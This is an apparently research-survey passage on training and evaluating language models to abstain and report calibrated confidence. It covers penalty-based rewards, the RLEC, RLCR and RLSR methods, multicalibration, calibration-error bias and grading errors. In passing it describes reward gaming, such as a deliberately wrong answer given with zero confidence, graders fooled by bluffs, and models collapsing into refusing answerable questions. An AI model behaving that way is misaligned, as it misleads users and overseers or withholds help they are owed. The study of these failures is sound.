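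A developer can also use these models in sequence, giving each question to the most cautious model first and passing it to the next most cautious if that one abstains. On MATH, the full sequence answered 90.0% of problems correctly and 10.0% wrongly. Leaving out the final model, which was trained with no penalty for wrong answers, gave 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong. When an error would do serious harm, the sequence should therefore stop before that model and pass the question to a person, since a model trained to guess will answer whatever the others declined.

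Penalties can also go too far. At L = 20, the puzzle model abstained on everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how this can happen to a model that could still earn points. Suppose it begins by answering nearly every question, and this loses points on average. Training then lowers its general tendency to answer, including on questions it would get right. If a is the probability of answering, the strength of the training signal on that tendency is proportional to

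a(1 − a)

The factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers, is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when a is 0.01. A model that has almost stopped answering rarely produces an answer that could be rewarded, so it has little chance to learn that some answers are. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behavior, but Che and colleagues prove that the same factor weakens this pull too.

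The collapse is easy to miss because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points. In their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten updates to stop answering questions it could still solve. The proof covers only simplified models, so the evidence that the mechanism operates in ordinary language models comes from these experiments. A collapse may be temporary. The puzzle model trained at L = 10 declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but only about 10% by step 300.

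### One model per penalty, or one that reads it

Training a separate model for every penalty takes a lot of compute, and a user's stakes may not match any of the penalties used. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained a single model on MATH with penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, scored slightly higher than the model trained with varying penalties. That model had apparently learned to be moderately cautious, mostly regardless of the stated penalty.

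*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to the arithmetic of GRPO, a widely used training method. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, for example, six replies might be wrong and two might abstain.

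| | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Signal for abstaining, undivided | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| Signal for abstaining, divided | 1.73 | 1.73 |

After the division, the model gets the same push towards abstaining whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the training signal only in groups that contain all three of correct answers, errors and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

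The division may also explain a puzzling result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), which trained separate models with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and different rewards for abstaining. When abstaining also earned −1, the models answered nearly everything. A reward of −0.9 should make abstaining worthwhile only when an answer is less than 5% likely to be correct, yet the share of questions answered fell abruptly. A reward of 0, which moves the threshold to 50%, made little additional difference. When a group contains only errors and abstentions, the division makes a 0.1-point advantage for abstaining over an error count as much as a 1-point advantage.

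He and colleagues removed the division and called their method RLEC. Without the division, a target close to 1 brings a penalty so large that it can outweigh the training signal from other targets, so they gradually reduced the rewards and penalties for high targets during training. They reduced both by the same factor, which left the threshold unchanged. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions from mathematics and HotpotQA, with a target accuracy in each prompt, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. When they repeated the earlier method, its abstention rate hardly changed with the target.

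A single model can therefore learn to respond to a stated accuracy target, but this one did not reach it. A user who asks for 90% accuracy and gets 81% sees almost twice the error rate that the target allows. At the corresponding penalty of 9, each answer would lose 0.9 points on average, so the user would do better with no answers.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can answer every question and state its confidence, leaving a program to apply the threshold. The reward then has to make honesty pay. The Brier score does this. If the model states confidence r, it loses (r − 1)² when the answer is correct and r² when it is wrong. For an answer that is correct with probability q, the expected loss is

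q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the model's stated confidence, and (r − q)² is zero only when r = q, so the model does best by reporting its true belief. With a 0.7 chance of being correct, stating 0.7 loses 0.21 on average, stating 0.5 loses 0.25 and stating 1 loses 0.30. Squaring the gap is essential because if the penalty were the plain distance between r and the outcome, stating 0.7 would lose 0.42 on average and stating 1 only 0.30. Training would then encourage the model to exaggerate its confidence.

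If a model is trained on the Brier score alone, it can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a method by Damani and colleagues, fixes this by adding a point for a correct answer. When the model honestly reports its probability q of being correct, its expected reward is q − q(1 − q), or q², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

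*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward in another form, giving 2r − r² for a correct answer and −r² for a wrong one, where r is the model's confidence. On factual questions, training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy changed little, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.358 would be calibrated on average but would have a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model had learned to give higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be correct, as well as to lower its confidence overall.

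Guo and colleagues also trained models to write a marker, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, at doubtful points in their reasoning. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. These rewards set an implicit threshold, because using the marker raises the expected score only when the chance of being correct is below 2/3.5, or about 57%. A developer who wanted more warnings about doses than about dates would have to change the rewards and train again.

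Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain may come from the model finishing more of its replies, since the share that ended with an answer in the required form also rose, from 59% to almost 100%. The researchers also used the marker and a probe to decide when to look something up. This triggered lookups for 576 of 653 wrong answers, and 83% of all lookups were for wrong answers.

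In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly reward a model for faithful calibration, which means stating a confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample, a faithful confidence is close to 1, while the Brier score would reward a confidence close to 0 because the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues add a smaller reward for matching the facts, but anyone reading such a confidence score still needs to know whether training aimed to match it to the model's consistency or to the facts.

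Rewarding a confidence report has two advantages over penalising errors. First, the training contains no penalty, so one model can serve both the student and the nurse if the program applies a different confidence threshold to each. Second, the model states a confidence for every answer, so the training signal doesn't disappear as it does when a model stops answering. Che and colleagues recommend this design for the second reason, and report that it raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

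### Rewards for the whole risk–coverage curve

Luo and colleagues object that calibration does not guarantee a good ranking of answers by risk, which a program needs if it releases only the safest ones. Their method, reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), rewards the model for a small area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage.

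The program pools the replies to many questions and ranks them by stated confidence. A correct reply earns a weight that grows with its rank, and a wrong one loses the same weight. For N replies, the weight of the reply ranked k, counting from the least confident, is

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − k + 1)

With five replies ranked from least to most confident, the weights on their errors are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. An error in the most confident reply counts about eleven times as much as one in the least confident, because a system that raises its confidence threshold withholds the most confident reply last. In training, Luo and colleagues ranked 1,536 replies at a time.

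The table compares RLSR with RLCR and the usual reward on Qwen2.5-7B. It shows results on HotpotQA after training on the same kind of question. The last two columns use only questions that all three models answered correctly or all three answered wrongly.

| Reward | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Calibration error | Confidence when right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
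| Usual | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 53.5% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 66.0% | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.52 |

RLCR's confidence matched its average accuracy but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. RLSR distinguished them much better, although its confidence scores can't be read as probabilities of being right. RLSR's advantage was smaller on six other datasets, where its area was 0.41, compared with 0.46 for RLCR and 0.44 for the model before this training (lower is better).

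A test on medical exam questions shows how far this is from practical use. Luo and colleagues took the models trained on HotpotQA and looked for a threshold that gave 75% accuracy on MedQA, choosing it on 1,272 questions and testing it on another 1,273. No threshold worked for the model trained with the usual reward. RLCR's threshold released 18 answers (1.4%), of which 13 (72.2%) were correct, and RLSR's released 38 (3.0%), of which 30 (78.9%) were correct. With so few answers, RLSR's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the low 60s to about 90%, so the test does not establish that it meets the target.

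The area also averages over levels of coverage that a cautious user would never choose. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead bases the reward on the largest share of questions the model can answer within several chosen error limits. A developer could set strict limits to focus training on the answers that matter for questions where an error would do serious harm.

### Training the model or adding a filter

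In their main experiment, Terven and colleagues compared training the answering model with leaving it unchanged and training something else to check its answers. For the first approach, they tried four versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, with the threshold in the prompt. For the second, the unchanged model wrote an answer, and a program released it if the answer's estimated probability of being correct exceeded the threshold. One estimate came from the model's own P(True), recalibrated on 500 questions. The other came from the selector, a second copy of the model with extra weights trained on 8,000 answers labelled right or wrong, and was recalibrated in the same way.

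The answering model was trained with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 and tested at 0.65 and 0.85. The table shows the average of the scores at the two test thresholds for the best of the four trained versions. The scale is the same as in their early experiment, where always abstaining scores 0.

| | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Selective risk | NQ-Open: score | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
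| Original model | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Trained to abstain | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| P(True) filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered on average 50% more questions than the P(True) filter, with a lower error rate, and it scored higher in all three training runs. Coverage differed most at the stricter threshold, where the P(True) filter released 2 of 2,000 answers and the selector released 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong. The researchers also reviewed 150 replies from the two datasets and found 40 correct ones that exact matching against reference answers had marked wrong. Correcting those labels barely changed the selector's score advantage on TriviaQA.

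No method beat always abstaining on NQ-Open, though both filters still used their calibration from TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.85, the selector should have released only answers with less than a 15% chance of being wrong. It released 4.3% of all answers, and a third of those were wrong. It still ranked answers better than P(True) did (AUROC 0.79 against 0.65), but the TriviaQA calibration had put the cut-off in the wrong place for NQ-Open.

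The versions trained by reinforcement learning varied so much from run to run that the study can't establish which design choices helped. They also responded weakly to the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points in the best version and by 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the threshold in the prompt. Terven and colleagues had already left out the division by the standard deviation, so removing it is not enough by itself. They used the fully shrunken reward throughout training, whereas RLEC reaches it only at the end. He and colleagues report that using it throughout makes it harder for a model to learn to vary its abstention. The small training set of 504 questions may also matter.

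### What models learn about their own accuracy

A filter or a confidence report can be no more reliable than the evidence it uses. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions. Accuracy here meant the probability a model would give to the correct option. The questions covered several sciences, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers always tested the models on topics left out of training.

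The correlation between stated confidence and this probability was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. The two figures come from different methods, a number the model wrote and a probe of its internal state, so training may not account for the whole difference.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with answer consistency, which measures how much of the probability falls on one option, right or wrong. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in science and medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training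 data, the closer the confidence tended to be to consistency.

Consistency and accuracy usually agree, because a capable model that always picks the same option is usually right. They differ when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose a model gives four cities probabilities of 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Its consistency is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, whichever city has the 0.95. If the correct answer is Canberra, the model's accuracy is 0.95 when it gives Canberra 0.95, but 0.02 when it gives Sydney 0.95 and Canberra 0.02. Confidence that tracks consistency is the same in both cases. Qwen3.5-9B often had high confidence on medical questions where it reliably chose the wrong option, and its confidence never fell below 25%, the score of a random guess.

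Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used 100 TriviaQA questions in a much smaller study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. In four of one model's nine errors and two of another's eight, all the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. That is too few to estimate a rate, but such errors occur in ordinary trivia.

A model can judge its answers better on questions similar to its training data, because it has learned from the labels which kinds of question it gets wrong. Yax and colleagues compare this to an outside observer who has watched the model's performance. Rare questions have few such labels. For example, a model that has learned an outdated maximum dose for a rarely used drug may give that dose every time. If its training included no similar questions, its confidence will reflect only how consistently it gives that answer.

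A stricter threshold offers little protection when a model is confident in its wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 rare questions, with confidence below 0.99 on 200 and above 0.99 on the other 800, of which 24 are wrong. A threshold of 0.99 would remove the 200 but let through all 24 errors. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses L = 100, the errors would lose 2,400 points and the correct answers would earn 776. Testing the model on labelled questions from the same field could reveal the problem, as could checking its answers against a source that does not share its mistakes.

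Most of the models in the study have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and none reasoned before choosing an option. Larger models that reason first may catch some errors of this kind.

### Costly questions and hard questions

These methods teach models more than a fixed rate of abstention. The puzzle models trained with moderate penalties declined 5 to 10% of easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of hard ones, and the answers they did give were more accurate. It is less clear whether a model learns its own weak points or only which questions are hard for models in general, since Moon found that OLMo 3 learned about as well from a different model's labels as from its own.

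None of this training could have taught a model to recognise which questions are more serious to get wrong. In each experiment, either every question carried the same penalty, or the researchers assigned penalties without regard to what the questions were about. A question about a drug was no more likely to carry a high penalty than one about a film, so a model could not learn to predict the penalty from the wording. RLCR and RLSR do not represent how serious an error would be. In RLSR, a wrong dose and a wrong release date are penalised equally if they have the same rank.

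A model trained this way would be careful with questions where an error would do serious harm only when those questions were also hard. The medical image study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest on the questions where errors would be most harmful in one dataset, and highest on such questions in another. If a model is 95% likely to be right about a common dose, a training penalty of 9 for a wrong answer teaches it to answer, though it should abstain if the real penalty is 100.

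To test whether training can do more, researchers could set each question's penalty by the harm an error would do, without stating the penalty in the prompt. Questions with high and low penalties would need to be equally hard, so that the model could not infer the penalty from the difficulty. Researchers would then test the model on new topics and on pairs such as the nurse and the student, who ask the same question for different purposes. The training would be worthwhile only if the model's caution carried over to these new cases, because a program could look up the right threshold for questions that people have already labelled by harm.

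## Checking doubts against error rates on each kind of question

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Of the 800 answers to trivia questions, 700 (87.5%) are correct. Of the 200 answers about drug doses, 100 (50%) are correct. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 answers are correct, which matches the stated confidence, so the overall calibration error is zero. But the system is overconfident by 30 percentage points about doses and underconfident by 7.5 about trivia.

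If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a correct one gains, the threshold is 0.75 and the system gives all 1,000 answers. The trivia answers then earn 400 points and the dose answers lose 200. The total is still positive, so neither the score nor the calibration error shows that the system should have withheld every answer about a dose.

### What pooling hides

The result depends on whether one combines the answers before or after calculating the error.

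| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Pool all the answers | 0.00 |
| Calculate each group's error, weight by number of answers | 0.12 |
| Calculate each group's error, weight the groups equally | 0.19 |
| Doses only | 0.30 |

This happens with real systems. *Zuse* (2026) describes a family of models that choose among listed options in European languages. The researchers calculated the calibration error for each source of questions, and the average, weighted by the number of questions, was 0.035, more than twice the pooled figure. For the larger model, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from about 7 points in one direction to 9 in the other. The gaps depended more on the task than on the language, so the researchers advise recalibrating for a new task but see less need to for a new language.

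Weighting groups equally stops the largest one from dominating the average. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses this method because easy subjects would otherwise mask poor calibration on hard ones. In the test set of *Chinese Decision* (2026), about 66% of the questions with a single correct answer are medical, so a pooled result mostly reflects medicine rather than law or finance. But an equally weighted average can still hide differences between groups. In the example above, the average is 0.19, but someone asking about a dose needs to know about the 0.30.

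### Calibration within groups

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, point out that a system that is perfectly calibrated overall can still be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states. They describe two stricter requirements.

Group-conditional unbiasedness requires the average confidence in each group to equal the share of correct answers. Multicalibration requires this at every level of confidence within each group. Suppose one group consists of 200 answers about doses, 100 given at 0.9 confidence and 100 at 0.5, and 70% of each set are correct. The average confidence is 0.70, so the group meets the first requirement. It doesn't meet multicalibration, because the answers at 0.9 are overconfident by 20 points. A threshold of 0.75 would release only those overconfident answers.

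The groups can overlap. A question in Portuguese about a child's dose belongs to the groups for doses, children and Portuguese. Correcting confidence for one group can make it less accurate for another, so the standard algorithm works in rounds. It finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error, shifts the confidence of those answers by the average gap, and repeats until every group is within a tolerance.

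That tolerance is looser for rare groups. In Detommaso and colleagues' definition, the average squared gap in a group must be below

α / (the group's share of all answers)

If α is 0.001, the typical gap can be about 4 points for a group with half of all answers and about 32 points for a group with 1% of them. So if questions about doses were rare enough, a system could count as multicalibrated and still be as overconfident about doses as the one in the first example.

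Multicalibration also needs a lot of labelled data. Twenty groups and ten confidence levels make 200 combinations, so 100 labelled answers for each would take 20,000 in total if the groups did not overlap. With only a few answers per combination, some of the algorithm's corrections reflect chance. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting all the confidence scores above or below a given level together, which gives each correction more data.

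They form groups by clustering similar prompts and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. A developer could add a question such as "Could a wrong answer injure someone?" to group prompts by severity, though the grouping would be only as reliable as the model's judgement of harm.

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which groups of questions matter. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method for finding them using the residual, which is the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus the confidence. At a confidence of 0.80, a correct answer has a residual of 0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. The dose answers in the first example have an average residual of −0.3, which means the model is overconfident by 0.3 on them. The method learns to place questions with similar residuals near each other, then averages the residuals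 in each neighbourhood.

In an artificial test with 10,000 points in three clusters, the estimated gaps correlated at 0.95 with the true ones, even though the pooled results looked nearly calibrated. Across four benchmarks and twelve language models, some combinations of model and benchmark had clear regions of overconfidence and underconfidence, while others were miscalibrated in much the same way throughout. The method discourages very small neighbourhoods because a few residuals are mostly noise. It could therefore miss a rare kind of question, so developers should still define groups for the dangerous questions they know about.

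### How bins and small samples distort the error

Calibration error compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, so opposite errors can cancel out in a wide bin. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains 100 answers with confidence 0.81, of which 91 are correct, and 100 with confidence 0.89, of which 79 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin's gap is zero, although each set of answers is off by 10 points.

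Small samples usually have the opposite effect. Even if a system is perfectly calibrated, the share of correct answers in a bin will differ a little from its confidence by chance. Because the calculation ignores the sign of each gap, these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. For a bin of m answers that are each correct with probability p, the average gap due to chance is roughly

0.8 × √( p(1 − p) / m )

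The table applies this to a perfectly calibrated system whose answers are each 80% likely to be correct.

| Answers per bin | Calibration error due to chance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.032 |
| 500 | 0.014 |
| 2,000 | 0.007 |

A rare kind of question can look worse calibrated just because it has fewer answers. With ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated system would still have a measured calibration error of about 0.07 on 200 dose answers and about 0.04 on 800 trivia answers.

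*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect on simulated image classifiers. With 200 examples and 15 bins of equal width, the calculation consistently gave a large calibration error for a perfectly calibrated model. Bins with equal numbers of examples were less biased, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derived upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bin.

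Roelofs and colleagues also propose adding bins, each with the same number of predictions, until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. For ten image classifiers, they used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods. Choices based on the usual measure matched those based on their best estimate of the true error in three cases, and choices based on the new measure matched in seven. For models that were already well calibrated, an older measure that estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it worked better.

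The number of bins does not always affect the calibration error. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports errors between 0.234 and 0.302 for five models, and each figure is the same to three decimal places with 10, 15 or 20 bins. One would expect this if the models were overconfident in every bin, because there would be no underconfidence to cancel out the overconfidence.

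*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by fitting a correction on some answers and measuring how much it improves the scores on others. A badly fitted correction can only lower this estimate, so the method may understate the error when labelled answers are scarce.

### Comparing the error with chance

A simulation can show how much calibration error to expect by chance. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Typedbench*, use the following procedure.

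1. Keep the system's confidence scores as they are.
2. Draw a new outcome for each answer, making it correct with a probability equal to its confidence.
3. Calculate the calibration error of these simulated outcomes.
4. Repeat this 200 times and take the average.

The ratio of the observed error to this average should be about 1 for a calibrated system and can reach about 1.5 by chance. For the 200 dose answers at 0.80, which all fall in one bin, the average is about 0.023, so the observed error of 0.30 gives a ratio of about 13.

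In their tests, the chance value with 500 answers ranged from 0.002 when the model was nearly certain to 0.049 when it spread its probability over several options. An error of 0.04 would be a clear sign of miscalibration in the first case but no sign of it in the second.

The ratio doesn't measure how serious the miscalibration is, because the chance value shrinks as the sample grows. With 20,000 dose answers instead of 200, the same 30-point gap would be about 130 times the chance value. A report should therefore give both the error and the ratio.

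### Overconfident on one question, underconfident on the next

Sharma and colleagues mainly tested models that return a probability for each listed option and do not write text: the hosted model Jev and the open models Laya (two versions) and Kev (three sizes). They also tested two ordinary language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-9B, which could only choose an option's letter.

The table shows the ratio and the direction of the error for three questions: what priority a support ticket should have, whether an email is phishing, and what kind of attack it is. To find the direction, the researchers fitted a temperature to bring the probabilities closer to the outcomes. A temperature above 1 means the model was overconfident.

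| Model | Ticket priority | Phishing or not | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.2, under | 4.3, under | 1.8, unclear |
| Laya, English | 3.3, over | 2.7, over | 5.4, under |
| Laya, typed decisions | 1.3, unclear | 7.0, over | 10.2, under |
| Kev-9B | 2.8, under | 3.4, under | 2.3, under |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4, over | 8.0, over | 6.5, over |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.9, over | 4.9, unclear | 3.1, under |

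Both versions of Laya were overconfident about whether an email was phishing and underconfident about the kind of attack. Lowering all of Laya's probabilities would improve its scores on the first question and worsen them on the second. Jev was underconfident on most questions but overconfident when judging the intent of a message sent to a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues conclude that each question needs its own correction.

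Underconfidence can also lead to bad decisions. One test treated missing a phishing email as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so it was worth flagging any email with more than a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being phishing. The option Jev rated more likely was correct for 98% of the emails. But Jev gave nearly all the legitimate emails more than a 4.8% chance of being phishing, so the threshold flagged 498 of 500 emails. Jev's scores separated its errors from its correct answers well, so recalibrating them on this question might have prevented most of the false alarms.

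Another test removed information the model needed. A ticket's priority depended partly on the customer's tier, and without the tier, two priorities fitted equally well. A calibrated model would have split its probability between them. The Kev models did this, but Jev still gave its preferred priority an average probability of 0.89. The syrup question is similar, because only the parent can supply the missing fact. A test set in which every question contains all the necessary information can't detect this kind of overconfidence.

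Sharma and colleagues generated the questions from templates, so the exact ratios may not carry over to real tickets and emails. Studies of models that state their confidence in words or numbers also find differences between kinds of question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated an average confidence of 88%, and their overconfidence varied between sets of questions. In one set with four levels of difficulty, overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) describes a model that was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on questions with unknowable answers.

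Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate of the fifteen models in *ConfidenceBench*, getting 82.7% of the questions right. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score among the models, at 0.103. A human tester had almost the same Brier score (0.105) but got only 70.5% of the questions right. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

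### How many cases a rare question needs

Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 answers without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The same numbers apply when each group has a separate threshold. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true error rate, and these figures are the smallest n that keep this chance at or below 5% when p equals the limit. Dividing 3 by the limit gives a quick approximation.

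A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error. One error raises the number of answers needed to about 470, and two raise it to about 630. The test therefore needs to be larger than the minimum, and the researchers should fix its size in advance. If they kept adding questions until the system passed, the 95% figure would no longer hold.

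Dangerous questions may also be hard to find. If one question in 1,000 concerns a child's dose, a random sample would need about 300,000 questions to contain 300 of them. Collecting these questions separately and reducing their weight when estimating the overall error rate takes less work. Labelling still takes a lot of time. If a pharmacist takes five minutes to check an answer, 3,000 answers take 250 hours.

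Rewording a few questions many times doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a 300-question test covers 30 facts about doses, each asked in ten ways. A model that has learned a wrong dose will probably get all ten versions wrong, so the test may be little more informative than 30 independent questions. Thirty answers without an error only show that the error rate is below about 9.5%.

*Chinese Decision* allows for this by resampling whole records when it calculates uncertainty, because several of its test questions can come from the same original record. Someone testing doses could resample whole drugs in the same way.

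### Questions without a correct answer

The user's later choice can sometimes serve as the correct answer to a question about preferences, which can't be checked in a reference work. Suppose a system gives each of 100 families a 0.70 chance of choosing lemon cake. If 70 of them choose it, the predictions were calibrated.

The prediction can influence the choice, though. If the system suggests lemon first, some families may pick it only because it was suggested. Researchers can ask families to choose before showing them the suggestion, or randomize the order of the options. They also have to count the people who leave without choosing, since they may have disliked every option.

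When a question can be read in several ways, the test of a reading is whether the user says they meant it. A clear question with many right answers, such as the one about Jupiter's moons, is still a question of fact.

Where reasonable people disagree, researchers can compare the system's prediction with the split in raters' judgements. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a gentle reply and 40 prefer a brisk one. A system that predicts 0.60 for the gentle reply matches the raters exactly. But if a researcher counts the majority's choice as correct, the system appears underconfident by 40 percentage points. A system that predicted 0.90 would score better, although it described the raters less accurately.

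The Brier score can use the raters' shares instead of a single correct answer. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares:

- Predicting 0.60 and 0.40 scores 0.
- Predicting 0.90 and 0.10 scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

*Chinese Decision* has 3,078 test questions with a spread of acceptable answers. It includes them in the Brier score but not in the accuracy or the calibration error.

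Pooling scores on questions of taste with scores on factual questions can hide serious overconfidence. Suppose the system gives a score of 0.60 to each of its answers to 100 questions of taste and 100 factual questions. A researcher counts all the taste answers as correct because they match the majority, but only 20 of the factual answers are correct. Together, 120 of the 200 answers, or 60%, count as correct, so the calibration error is zero.

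The numbers also mean different things. A score of 0.60 for a dose means there is a 60% chance that the dose is right. A score of 0.60 for banning cars from a city centre could mean that 60% of people support the ban, but it doesn't mean that the ban has a 60% chance of being the right policy.

### Errors in grading and severity labels

Calibration compares confidence with the grades, so it is only as reliable as the grader. Suppose a grader marks a share a of correct answers as wrong and a share b of wrong answers as correct. If the true share of correct answers is q, the measured share is

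q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

With a and b both at 2%, a set of answers that is 99% correct appears to be 97% correct, so its error rate looks three times as high as it is. A set that is 50% correct still appears to be 50% correct. Grading errors therefore distort the measured error rate most at high confidence, where the thresholds for dangerous questions lie.

Grading errors can also make a system look more accurate than it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that language models used as graders sometimes mark a wrong answer correct when it is a convincing bluff. If a grader accepted 20% of the wrong doses in the first example, accuracy on doses would appear to be 60% instead of 50%, and measured overconfidence would fall by a third.

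To correct for this, experts can grade a random sample again, including answers that the first grader marked correct, and use it to estimate a and b. The true share is then

q = (measured share − b) / (1 − a − b)

For the doses, this gives (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.50. The correction works poorly when errors are very rare. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers would flag about 30 in a set of 3,000 that contained no errors. An expert could clear those 30 quickly, but would also have to check the other answers to find any errors the grader missed.

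People can also disagree about which questions are serious, as the judges in ERRORQUAKE did about which errors were severe. Suppose two pharmacists agree that errors on 150 questions could cause serious harm, but only one of them thinks so about another 50. The system makes 3 errors on the first set and 10 on the second. Its error rate on serious questions is 2% by one pharmacist's labels and 6.5% by the other's, so whether it meets a 5% limit depends on who labelled the questions. A report can give both figures and describe the disputed questions. The labellers should do their work before seeing the system's answers, because a shocking mistake could make a question seem more serious.

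### How the format of a question affects abstention

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an "Unknown" option to questions that all had a definite answer. On true/false questions, three small commercial models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. On four-option questions, no model chose it more than 7.4% of the time on any dataset.

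Many of these abstentions were unnecessary. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and asked the same true/false questions, the models got about 66% right. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest with a 50% chance of being right, they knew about 32% of the answers. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect as removing it.

It is less clear that the true/false format caused the difference. Labelling the options A, B and C changed the abstention rate by at most 6.3 points. The true/false questions came from two collections of formal logic problems, while the four-option questions came mostly from exams. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the models abstained on at most 7.4% of the questions from LogiQA, a four-option reasoning test on which they were often wrong.

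In a logic problem, "Unknown" can also mean that the premises don't determine whether the conclusion is true. Both collections contain other problems for which this is the correct answer, so a model's "Unknown" may be a claim about the premises rather than an admission that it doesn't know. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the replies attributed the abstention to the question in at least 94.6% of cases. These replies are weak evidence about what caused the choice, but they fit this reading. Some of the 34.5% may therefore be ordinary wrong answers.

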